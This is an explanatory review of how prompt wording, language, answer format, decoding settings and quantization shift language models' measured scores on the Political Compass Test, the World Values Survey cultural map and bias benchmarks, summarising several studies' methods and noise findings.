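# How decoding settings, quantization and prompt format shift measured model values

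## What is being measured, and what stands between the model and the score?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots built on such models now answer questions about news, politics and morals, and researchers want to know which way the answers lean. They usually borrow a method from survey research. They give the model a questionnaire, often one written for people, turn its answers into a number, and publish that number as the model's political position or cultural values. *Measured values* is a neutral name for a model's score on a test of political leaning, moral or cultural values, or social bias. The term leaves open whether the score reflects anything like a belief.

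A person answers a questionnaire by reading each question and ticking a box. Before a model can answer one, the researcher must make about a dozen technical choices or accept the software's defaults, and several of these choices can change the model's answer. A *configuration* is one complete set of these choices.

### The tests

The best-known political questionnaire is the Political Compass Test (PCT), a website that dates from 2001. Its makers thought a single left–right line mixed up economic and social views. Their example is France's National Front, a party with extreme social attitudes whose economic policies were sometimes to the left of the French Socialists'. So the test has an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. It has 62 items, each a statement with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The score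 is a pair of coordinates, each between -10 and +10, with left and libertarian negative. One unit on either axis is a compass point.

Value surveys made for people are much larger. In the main one, the World Values Survey, interviewers ask people roughly 250 questions face to face, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 93,728 respondents in 64 countries for the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Studies of models often use only the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains the first axis, traditional against secular-rational values, as the weight of religious doctrine in a society, and the second, survival against self-expression values, as the freedom of individuals to plan their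 own lives. An item is a question such as how happy the respondent is, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the score is a point on the map.

Getting from ten answers to one point takes some statistics. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, first ran a principal component analysis on the human answers, a method that finds the few directions along which people differ most. They then standardised each of the model's answers against the human average and spread, and projected the result onto the first two components. A fixed rescaling gives the map position:

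$$x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$$

The two components explain 39% of the variation in the human answers, so two respondents can have the same position on the map and still disagree about a lot. One advantage of the map over the PCT is that a model's position can be compared with those of real countries, whereas the centre of the Political Compass is not the average of any known population.

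Social bias benchmarks come from computer science and test for stereotypes. Each item in BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) has a short scene with two people from different social groups, a question about which of them did something, and three answers, one of which amounts to "can't tell". Half of the items leave out the information needed to answer, which makes "can't tell" the correct answer. BBQ's scores are the share of correct answers and how far the answers that name a person lean towards the stereotype. Each item in StereoSet is a sentence or context with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless continuation. Its main bias score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotyped version to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 means no preference. Unlike BBQ questions, PCT statements have no correct answers, so researchers can't detect a faulty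 test run by checking whether the model answered correctly.

### From stored weights to a coordinate

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave all 62 PCT statements to four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. One of the statements is "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong."

**Precision.** A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produced, and developers commonly publish them at 16 bits each. *Quantization* means storing them with fewer bits, which rounds each weight more coarsely, since 16 bits allow 65,536 different patterns and 4 bits allow 16. Some methods also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs. Quantization saves memory. A model with eight billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 4 at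 4 bits. Kamal and colleagues ran their models at 4 bits because they also had to retrain them. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran each of eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Many people never choose the precision, because they download a version that somebody else has already quantized. People who use a commercial model over the internet generally cannot see its precision.

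**Question and options.** The statement needs an instruction ("Choose one of the following options"), the four answers, and usually a key for each, such as A to D or 1 to 4. A format that makes the model pick from the list is called a *forced choice*. Each part of this text can be written in different ways without changing its meaning. Debevc and colleagues used five phrasings of the instruction, four kinds of answer key, two layouts, four arrangements of labels and keys, and 14 languages. With optional introductions and assigned political personas, this made 134,400 combinations, of which they sampled 300 for each model, precision and persona. Testing so many variants is worthwhile because wording often changes the score more than decoding settings do.

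**Chat template and system prompt.** Before this text reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a *chat template*, a pattern of special markers and fixed text. The template matches the format used in training, where the markers separated the user's messages from the model's replies. It often has a slot for a *system prompt*, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. Tao and colleagues used that slot for the sentence "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." For the older GPT-3, they put the sentence and the question together in one message. Some templates insert their own system prompt when the researcher supplies none, so two people can type the same question and send the model different text.

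The program that runs the model is called the *inference engine*. Common ones are vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama. The engine splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the model's weights to compute a raw number, called a *logit*, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The engine, its version and the hardware are also settings, though people rarely think of them that way.

**Softmax and temperature.** A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

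$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over all the candidate tokens, and $T$ is the *temperature*. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits and a temperature above 1 narrows them. The ranking stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the keys for the four answers to the country statement have logits of 2.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5, and that no other token matters:

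| Temperature | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 66% | 24% | under 1% |
| 1 | 18% | 49% | 29% | 4% |
| 2 | 23% | 37% | 29% | 11% |

**Choosing a token.** *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, which here is "disagree". Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software decodes greedily instead. At any other temperature, the engine usually *samples*, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random draws, so the same seed should give the same answer if everything else is equal. Researchers cannot always set it. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, could do so for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's.

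Other decoding settings limit which tokens can be sampled. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Beam search instead follows several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. The defaults for these settings differ between models. In an experiment with written answers, Debevc and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations, which meant a temperature of 1.0 for Google's Gemma 3 and 0.6 or 0.7 for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Comparing two models at their default settings therefore doesn't guarantee that the settings are the same.

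A model's score can be computed without sampling an answer. In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues took the logits of the four answer keys, applied softmax to those four alone, and computed the average score implied by the resulting probabilities. This removes sampling noise and the effect of most decoding settings, although their formula still amounts to a temperature of 1. It also hides how much probability the model gave to anything other than the four keys. If the keys together held 2% of the probability and the other 98% lay on words that begin a refusal, the restricted softmax would still return four percentages that add up to 100.

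**Parsing.** When the model writes its answer out, someone has to match the text to one of the options. Tao and colleagues checked every response by hand and once had to extract "2, 1" from a full sentence about being a human living in Japan. Refusals also need a rule. Tao and colleagues recorded them as missing values. Kamal and colleagues discarded the whole questionnaire if a model failed on some of the statements, which is the main reason they had 2,693 completed tests out of a planned 2,880. Nguyen and Ahmad left a model off the cultural map if it consistently refused an item. Filling the gaps with the middle of the scale would have given every model a position, but some of those positions would have been made up.

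**Scoring.** The makers of the PCT keep its scoring formula private. Kamal and colleagues sent their answers to the website's server and got coordinates back. Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random answer sheets and worked out the formula from the results. On 50 sheets held back as a check, their version was typically off by about 0.003 compass points. The formula adds a fixed amount to one axis for each answer. Eighteen statements count on the economic axis, 43 on the social axis, and one on neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, or the social coordinate by 0.47.

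The country statement presumably belongs to the social axis. If its four answers are evenly spaced over 0.47 points, starting from 0 at "strongly disagree", then greedy decoding adds 0.16 points with the invented logits above. The average over the probabilities at temperature 1 is 0.19, and a single sampled run adds between 0 and 0.47. The gap between the greedy answer and the average is only 0.03, but there are 43 such statements. Gaps of this size largely cancel if they point in different directions, but add up to more than one compass point if they all point the same way, even though the model and its logits are unchanged.

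Published studies have made these choices quite differently:

| Study | Test | Models and precision | Temperature | Wordings | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Cultural map | Five GPT models through OpenAI's interface | 0 | 10 (one for GPT-3) | Written answers, checked by hand |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Cultural map | Nine local models through Ollama, three commercial | 0 or 1.0 locally, mostly provider defaults elsewhere | 30 | Written answers, parsed |
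| Kamal and colleagues | PCT and a similar test, 8 Values | Four local models, 4-bit | Two values | 10 | Written answers, sent to the test's server |
| Debevc and colleagues | PCT | Eight local models at 16, 8 and 4 bits | None set in the main experiment | 300 sampled configurations | Probabilities of the four answer keys |

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests distinguish *reliability*, whether a test gives the same result on repetition, from *validity*, whether it measures what its users claim it measures. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, points out that testers assume a person is fairly stable and attribute most of the inconsistency to the questionnaire. With a model, it notes, both the questionnaire and the model may be unstable.

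A perfectly reliable test can still be worthless. Debevc and colleagues calculated the score of a respondent that ignores the PCT statements and always picks the first answer listed, "strongly disagree". It gets about (0.0, +4.36) every time, well into the authoritarian half.

The reverse does not work. If a score measures some lasting property of a model, then it has to stay roughly the same while the model stays the same. Whatever movement there is between repetitions must come from somewhere else, such as the random draws or the phrasing. Once that movement is as large as the differences between models, a single score says little about which model produced it, and asking whether it reflects "culture" or "ideology" is premature. Nguyen and Ahmad turn this into a ratio for each model and question:

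$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator adds the standard deviation of the answers over ten seeds to the standard deviation over 30 wordings of the system prompt. Its denominator is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise is larger than the differences the test is meant to detect. The ratio is intended only as a check on reliability. It also depends on which other models are in the study, because a more varied group increases the denominator and makes every model look more reliable.

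"Repetition" can mean two things here, running the same prompt again or asking the same question in other words. Debevc and colleagues separate them with a standard identity from probability theory, where $C$ is a coordinate and $s$ a prompt configuration:

$$\text{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \text{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

*Response entropy* is the spread in the model's answer probabilities when the prompt stays fixed. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much the average answer moves when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. Greedy decoding hides response entropy and does not reduce prompt sensitivity. If a researcher runs one prompt twice at temperature 0 and gets the same coordinate both times, the match shows only that the software's output is repeatable.

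Evidence that a questionnaire is valid must come from outside it. Some such evidence exists for people. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to surveys like the World Values Survey correlate with their behavior. They warn against assuming the same of a model, whose answers to ten survey questions may not predict what it writes when asked for help with an email.

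## Which settings move the score most?

Debevc and colleagues found that the questionnaire's language, the instruction's wording and the answer format affected the political score most, and the precision of the weights affected it least. Nguyen and Ahmad found that noise from seeds and system prompts was larger than the differences between models for 42% of the combinations of model and question. The two studies used different questionnaires and read the answers in different ways, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

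### Choosing 300 configurations out of 134,400

Debevc and colleagues wanted to measure each setting's average effect across different values of the other settings. Changing one setting at a time from a fixed starting prompt might give results that hold only for that prompt, and running all 134,400 combinations was impractical. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers many settings with few runs.

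Eight rooks can stand on a chessboard so that every row and every column contains exactly one, even though they occupy only eight of the 64 squares. A Latin hypercube does the same in more than two dimensions. For 300 runs, the researcher divides the range of each setting into 300 equal slices, shuffles each setting's slices separately, and takes one slice from every list for each run. Language had 14 options with about 21 slices each, so each language came up in about 21 of the 300 questionnaires. Each instruction wording came up in about 60, and each type of answer key in about 75. Because of the shuffling, the Slovenian and French questionnaires had roughly the same mix of wordings and answer keys, so a difference between their average scores comes mostly from the language.

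Each block of 300 questionnaires covers one model at one precision with one persona setting. The eight models are four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion weights, and four sizes of Qwen 3, from 4 to 32 billion. The six persona settings are no persona, a centrist, and a person from each of the four corners of the compass. With three precisions, this makes 5,400 questionnaires per model and about 2.7 million answers across all eight models.

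### Scoring probabilities

The PCT website accepts only definite answers, and Debevc and colleagues had probabilities, so they needed the scoring formula itself. They encoded each of their random answer sheets as 248 zeros and ones, one for each possible answer to each statement, and used linear regression to find the weights that turn these into the website's coordinates. Regression can recover the difference between "agree" and "disagree", which is enough for scoring, but not the value of "agree" alone. Because every respondent gives exactly one answer to each statement, adding a constant to the weights of all four answers to one statement and subtracting it elsewhere leaves every score unchanged. Many statements had symmetrically spaced answers, which reduced the unknowns to 50 on the economic axis and 112 on the social axis, few enough to estimate from 322 answer sheets.

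Only the statement about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies by multinational companies counts on neither axis. The researchers went back to the website and tried all four answers, and the coordinates stayed the same.

The formula adds up each statement's contribution, so the average score over endless repetitions of a prompt equals the sum of the statements' average contributions. The researchers could calculate this sum exactly from the probabilities.

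With these weights, a respondent who picks answers at random will score at the centre on average, but the standard deviation of a single test is about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. The economic axis is noisier because it depends on fewer statements with heavier weights.

### Dividing the variation among the settings

The identity that separates response entropy from prompt sensitivity is the law of total variance. Debevc and colleagues took it a step further and divided prompt sensitivity among the individual settings:

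$$\text{Var}[C] \approx \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Var}[C \mid s]\big]}_{\text{response entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k} \sigma_k^2 + \sigma_{\text{res}}^2}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

As before, $C$ is a coordinate and $s$ is a prompt configuration. The first term is the variance at a fixed prompt, averaged over the prompts. Each $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance that one setting accounts for. For language, it depends on how far apart the average scores for the 14 languages are. The residual, $\sigma_{\text{res}}^2$, is the variation between prompts that no single setting explains. The equation is approximate because the shuffling leaves the settings slightly correlated.

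Suppose a study uses two prompts equally often, one in English and one in French. The average economic score is -2 in English and -3 in French, and the variance of the score at each prompt is 1, so response entropy is 1. Prompt sensitivity is the variance of -2 and -3, which is 0.25, and the total is 1.25. Running the English prompt a thousand times would give a precise estimate of its average but would not reveal that the French average is -3.

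The researchers estimated the effect of each setting with analysis of variance, which compares group averages. They analyzed each persona separately because opposite shifts would cancel in a pooled average. For example, if a model gives more extreme answers in English, English moves a left-wing persona to the left and a right-wing persona to the right.

Each effect is a standard deviation in compass points, so the effects do not simply add up. If one setting has an effect of 0.8 points and another 0.5, their combined effect is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.94$. Removing the smaller effect therefore reduces the total much less than removing the larger one.

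The economic score had more response entropy than the other score, as its heavier weights would suggest, but less residual prompt sensitivity, so the totals were similar. Lowering the temperature also shifts the balance between the two terms, because sharper probabilities turn some of the response entropy into prompt sensitivity.

### The size of the effects

Changing the language often moved the score by about 0.5 to 0.8 compass points. Moving two of the 18 economic answers by one step each, say from "disagree" to "agree", has about the same effect. If scores across languages have a standard deviation of this size, the scores for two languages picked at random will typically be 0.7 to 1.1 points apart. Debevc and colleagues found no simple divide between languages with a lot of training text and those with little. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move the score about as much as French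 or German.

The 0.8-point effect of language is small compared with the effect of personas. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an average economic coordinate of -2.73 without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and -7.42 as a Marxist. The personas usually kept their relative positions in every language.

Differences between models are often much smaller than differences between personas, and the test language can change how two models compare. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the PCT to five models in English, Spanish and French. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five changed order when the test was in Spanish or French instead of English, depending on the language and the axis, although some of the models had close scores to begin with. The overall pattern held in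 a second, independent translation, but the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, depended on the wording and the political questionnaire.

Language may matter less on other tests. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues found negligible overall differences across five western European languages, using 239 statements from voting advice applications. The study included only the six of 15 screened models that passed its robustness checks, so it may have excluded the models most sensitive to language.

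Debevc and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction and the arrangement of the options also affected the scores, particularly in some analyses of the social axis. Putting the options before the statement instead of after it consistently had a smaller effect than changing the language.

Precision had the smallest effect. The paper's discussion calls quantization "overall not a significant factor", but its reported tests detected an effect on both axes for all seven models above 1 billion weights, except on the social axis of the largest Qwen model (p = 0.054). With 5,400 questionnaires per model, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, so precision probably has a real but small effect on the average coordinate. Many answers can still change without moving the average much if the changes cancel out.

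Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, found something similar when they gave personality questionnaires to 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They wrote five versions each of the task instruction, the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E), the questionnaire item and the persona description, and measured how far each model's answer probabilities moved along a five-point scale. On the main questionnaire, two prompts with the same meaning gave answers about half a step to one full step apart on average. For most models, changing the instruction or the symbols moved the answers further than rewording the item or the persona. The common robustness check of paraphrasing only the questions would have missed these larger effects for most of the models.

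### A score near zero in a small model

The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion weights, stayed close to the centre of the compass under every persona. This could mean that its answers are centrist or that it ignores the statements. Debevc and colleagues varied the order of the labels and answer keys so that habits such as always choosing the first option would cancel out on average, so a model that ignores the statements also scores near (0, 0).

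To tell these cases apart, they calculated two numbers from the most probable answer to each statement. *Directional agreement* is the share of answers that move the score in the expected direction, which is libertarian-left when the model has no persona. A model that ignores the statements scores 0.50 on this measure. *Extremeness* is the share of answers that are "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

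| Model and condition | Directional agreement (economic / social) | Extremeness (economic / social) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no persona | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no persona | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, centrist persona | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.26 |

The 1B model chose a "strongly" answer almost four times out of five, which would be unusual for a moderate. Its strong answers pointed in both directions equally often, so they cancelled out. Its directional agreement was also 0.50 under all the political personas, so telling it to play a Marxist or an authoritarian made no detectable difference to the direction of its answers. When the 27B model played a centrist, it answered more like a moderate and mostly chose the milder options, although they still leaned the same way as before.

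The lean was easier to detect in larger models. Without a persona, economic directional agreement rose with size from 0.50 to 0.71 in the Gemma family and from 0.55 to 0.67 in the Qwen family. A chart of raw coordinates would show the larger models further from the centre, at least partly because they respond to the content of the statements. Readers could misread that chart as evidence that models become more ideological as they grow.

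A weak signal can also look like robustness. The wording of the persona and the optional introduction had no statistically significant effect on the 1B model's score on either axis, because there was so little signal for them to change. Similarly, Schwager and colleagues found that some parts of the prompt barely affected the answers of a Llama model with 1 billion weights, and attributed this to the model failing to process those parts. Its answers were still less stable overall than those of the larger Llama models, mainly because its answers depended on the answer symbols.

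### Noise compared with the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models the ten questions of the cultural map. They measured seed noise with a single prompt. To measure wording noise, they used 30 system prompts that combined ten descriptions of the respondent (such as "an average human being", "a typical person" and "a world citizen") with three tones. In the standard tone, they just told the model that it was responding to a survey question. In the friendly tone, they used phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and in the combative tone, they told the model to be direct or frank. They kept the survey questions the same.

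For example, one question asks which national goals matter most, such as keeping order or protecting free speech. GPT-4o's answers had a seed noise of 0.42 and a wording noise of 1.14, and the models' averages had a standard deviation of 0.67. The noise-to-signal ratio is (0.42 + 1.14) / 0.67, or about 2.3, so the noise in GPT-4o's answers was more than twice the typical difference between models.

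Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because of refusals. The median ratio among the other 117 was 0.87, with 49 pairs above 1 and 14 of those above 2. The highest ratio, 5.56, came from AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, on whether abortion is justifiable.

Adding the two noise terms gives an upper bound on the combined noise, so it is the cautious choice for a researcher deciding whether to call a measurement reliable. But it also increases the number of failures, which are the paper's main result. If the two sources are independent, the usual formula is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never larger than the plain sum. With that formula, the rounded figures in the paper's appendix put about 37 of the 117 pairs above 1, or 32% instead of 42%, and GPT-4o drops from six unreliable questions to three.

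| Model | Median ratio (sum) | Questions above 1 (sum) | Questions above 1 (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| AceGPT-7B | 0.93 | 4 of 9 | 3 |
| Phi3-Mini | 0.99 | 5 of 10 | 3 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.10 | 5 of 10 | 4 |
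| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 | 3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.34 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 7 of 10 | 6 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 | 8 |

The three commercial models are not properly comparable with the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no seed to vary, so its seed noise is zero on every question. Nguyen and Ahmad treat the seed noise of the OpenAI models as a lower bound too, so the true ratios for all three models could be higher. Still, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini is hard to attribute to the procedure, since both were run in the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may rephrase or hedge its answers more, which their parser would count as a different answer, but they have no direct evidence for this.

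For the nine local models, seed noise was larger than wording noise on a little over half of the questions, and wording noise was larger on fewer than a quarter. This doesn't contradict the importance of wording in the PCT study, because Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the system prompt and kept the language, answer format and option order fixed. They also measured seed noise at a temperature of 1.0, where it is easy to see. Seed noise is also easier to deal with, because averaging over more runs of the same prompt reduces it but doesn't remove a shift caused by the wording.

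Changing only the tone of the system prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the cultural map, a distance comparable to those between real countries. Mistral-7B moved the most, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and the combative tone raised the secular-rational coordinate by 0.51. If every study used the same tone, this shared shift would do little harm to comparisons between models, but it would still bias comparisons between models and countries.

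A model can have a low ratio even when its answers change often. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its reference answer with 25 of the 29 other system prompts. Its ratio on this question was still only 0.57, because the models disagreed with each other even more.

The wording of the survey question can also affect the ratio. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" in the respondent's life, because AceGPT-7B often refused the original question about how important God is. The median ratio for this question was 1.45 with the new wording and 0.95 after they went back to the original.

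### Combinations of settings

Both studies estimate the effect of each setting separately and provide little evidence about interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another. For example, a combative tone might matter in English but not in French. Within one block of 300 questionnaires, each pairing of a language with an instruction wording appears only about four times, and each combination of language, wording and answer key about once. Debevc and colleagues could pool their blocks to study some pairings, but their published analysis leaves interactions in the residual. Nguyen and Ahmad measured seed noise with a single system prompt, so their data can't show whether a friendly or combative prompt makes a model's answers more random.

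A setting that has little effect on its own can still interact strongly with another. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a safety test in which three models judged whether other models' replies were safe. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A wording that made one judge stricter could make another more lenient, and these effects mostly cancelled out in the average, so anyone who measured only separate effects would have concluded that wording hardly matters.

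Value tests also show signs of interactions. The reversed rankings that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found are an interaction between language and model, since two models can change places only if changing the language shifts their scores by different amounts. Schwager and colleagues ran all 3,125 combinations of their prompt variants for each questionnaire item. They could have measured interactions with this data, but they calculated only the separate effects and attributed much of the remaining variation to interactions between parts of the prompt. They also found that the Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and the Llama models to the answer symbols, so the most stable format for one model may not be the most stable for another.

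### Newer models

Debevc and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion weights from two families, and the newest model in Nguyen and Ahmad's study was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The limited evidence on more recent chatbots is more reassuring. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini Flash 3.6 and a Mistral chatbot through their ordinary chat interfaces. Each chatbot scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents from -5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days.

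When the same chatbot received an identical prompt twice on one day, its scores differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini models and 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from different chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except for the two Opus settings, which differed by 0.38. So the differences between models were mostly larger than the random variation. Different chatbots disagreed about whether an action was good or bad in only about 4% of comparisons.

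The order of the 40 actions changed every day, and scores differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day. Vasilyev thinks the new order is the most likely reason. The prompt otherwise stayed the same, and its detailed descriptions of what each score meant probably made the answers more consistent. The study did not vary the language, the instruction or the answer format, which were the settings that most influenced the older models.

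## How much do wording and answer format change the answers?

By early 2024, researchers had been giving the Political Compass Test to chatbots for about a year, and they often reported that the chatbots leaned left and libertarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked whether small changes to the test would change such results. They found 12 earlier articles that had used the test to evaluate a language model. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers, and some of these didn't print the exact prompt. Only three tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompts. All 12 tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and seven tested no other model. Eight didn't report their decoding settings, and six of those probably ran each prompt once at a non-zero temperature.

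Röttger and colleagues then tested ten models at temperature 0: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B (which is based on Mistral), and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first gave the models only each statement and the four options, with no instruction to choose. They counted a response as valid if it picked exactly one option. Zephyr, both GPT-4 models and the older GPT-3.5 gave no valid responses to the 62 statements. The Llama models gave valid responses to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements, and one of the Mistral models had the highest rate, 75.8%.

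Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, often before discussing the statement anyway. In 63 it argued for both sides, and in 22 for one side. Only six were refusals to answer. "Both sides have a point" is a reasonable reply to many PCT statements, but the test doesn't offer it as an option.

Next they added one of four sentences to the prompt to force a choice. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model gave 100% valid answers with all four sentences. The GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6%, and the GPT-4 models still gave few or none. The Llama models complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Which models get a score therefore depends on the forcing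 sentence.

Some earlier researchers defended forcing a model to choose an answer as a way to bring out its hidden biases. Röttger and colleagues object that a side the model takes only when forced is weak evidence of its normal behavior. Their objection also applies to Debevc and colleagues' main experiment, which forces a choice by scoring only the four answer keys.

### Rewording the question

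For the paraphrase test, Röttger and colleagues kept the statements, the options and the forcing sentence fixed and wrote ten versions of the opening question. They used the newer GPT-3.5 and the older Mistral 7B, which had given the most valid answers. The two most distant results for each model were:

| Model | The question asks | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | for its "perspective" | -3.6 | -5.2 |
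| Mistral 7B | how it "perceives" the statement | -6.0 | -3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | how it "perceives" the statement | -1.5 | -1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | to "state" its opinion | -3.2 | -4.4 |

Each pair is about 3 compass points apart, which is further than Joe Biden was from Donald Trump on the PCT website's 2020 chart. The "perceives" wording gave the more left-wing of Mistral's two results but the more centrist of GPT-3.5's, so researchers can't correct for a wording by subtracting a fixed amount. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter with all ten wordings.

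The 3-point gap is between the two most distant of ten results. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two most distant of ten points on a plane are typically nearly four standard deviations apart, so this gap suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 0.8 points on each axis. That is about the size of the largest language effects that Debevc and colleagues later measured.

Individual answers were less stable than the coordinates. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It gave contradictory answers like these to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral to 14.

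Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, used 50 automatic paraphrases of each of seven value statements. One statement was that someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures. Llama 3.1 8B's answer was "no" to a version about "innocent individuals" and "yes" to a version about a person who has not committed any crime.

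Haller and colleagues also made the answers steadier by first showing the model 60 other political questions with one elected Swiss politician's answers. They repeated this for every politician in their data and averaged the predictions, which varied less between paraphrases. But this measures something different from the usual test, because the model is predicting how a particular person would answer. They define bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes. If 60% of the politicians agreed and the model's average was 45%, the bias would be -15 points. The average size of the bias fell from 28.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 5.0 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Part of that drop may only mean that larger models are better at predicting politicians' answers.

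Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, ran the PCT on six models with 420 prompt variations and collected about 156,000 answers. Adding demographic details to the prompt changed the scores significantly. This is sometimes desirable, since a researcher who asks a model to answer as a member of some group wants the answer to change. More surprisingly, similar arguments recurred in the models' written reasons across models and prompts, even when the final answers were opposed. The models seem to have a fairly stable set of arguments about a topic, though the prompt can change which answer they choose.

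Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested how well a general conclusion holds under this kind of variation. They took 89 statements from the PCT and from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, wrote each in three versions, and combined every version with ten prompt openings, one of them empty. Eleven models answered every combination three times, giving 88,110 answers. The instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests, leaned left with nearly every opening, although GPT-4 was close to the centre. The base models, trained only to continue text, showed no such pattern. The base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when prompted for its opinion and strongly right when prompted with "Please respond to the provided statement."

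The opening that asked for a number from 1 to 5, instead of free text, caused far larger shifts than the others, and the shifts followed no particular pattern. Faulborn and colleagues trained a classifier to label the free-text answers and dropped the third of the data on which the classifier was less than 90% confident. If many of the dropped answers were hedged, the remaining ones make the models look more decided than they were.

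The choice of statements also matters. GPT-3.5 agreed with a PCT statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to make sure everyone is provided for. Many people would agree with both, but the first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing.

### Written answers

People rarely send chatbots a list of four options. In their last test, Röttger and colleagues asked for free text instead, for example a blog post giving an opinion on the statement. They still told the model to take a clear stance, so that the format would be the main difference. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human labels on 199 of 200 texts.

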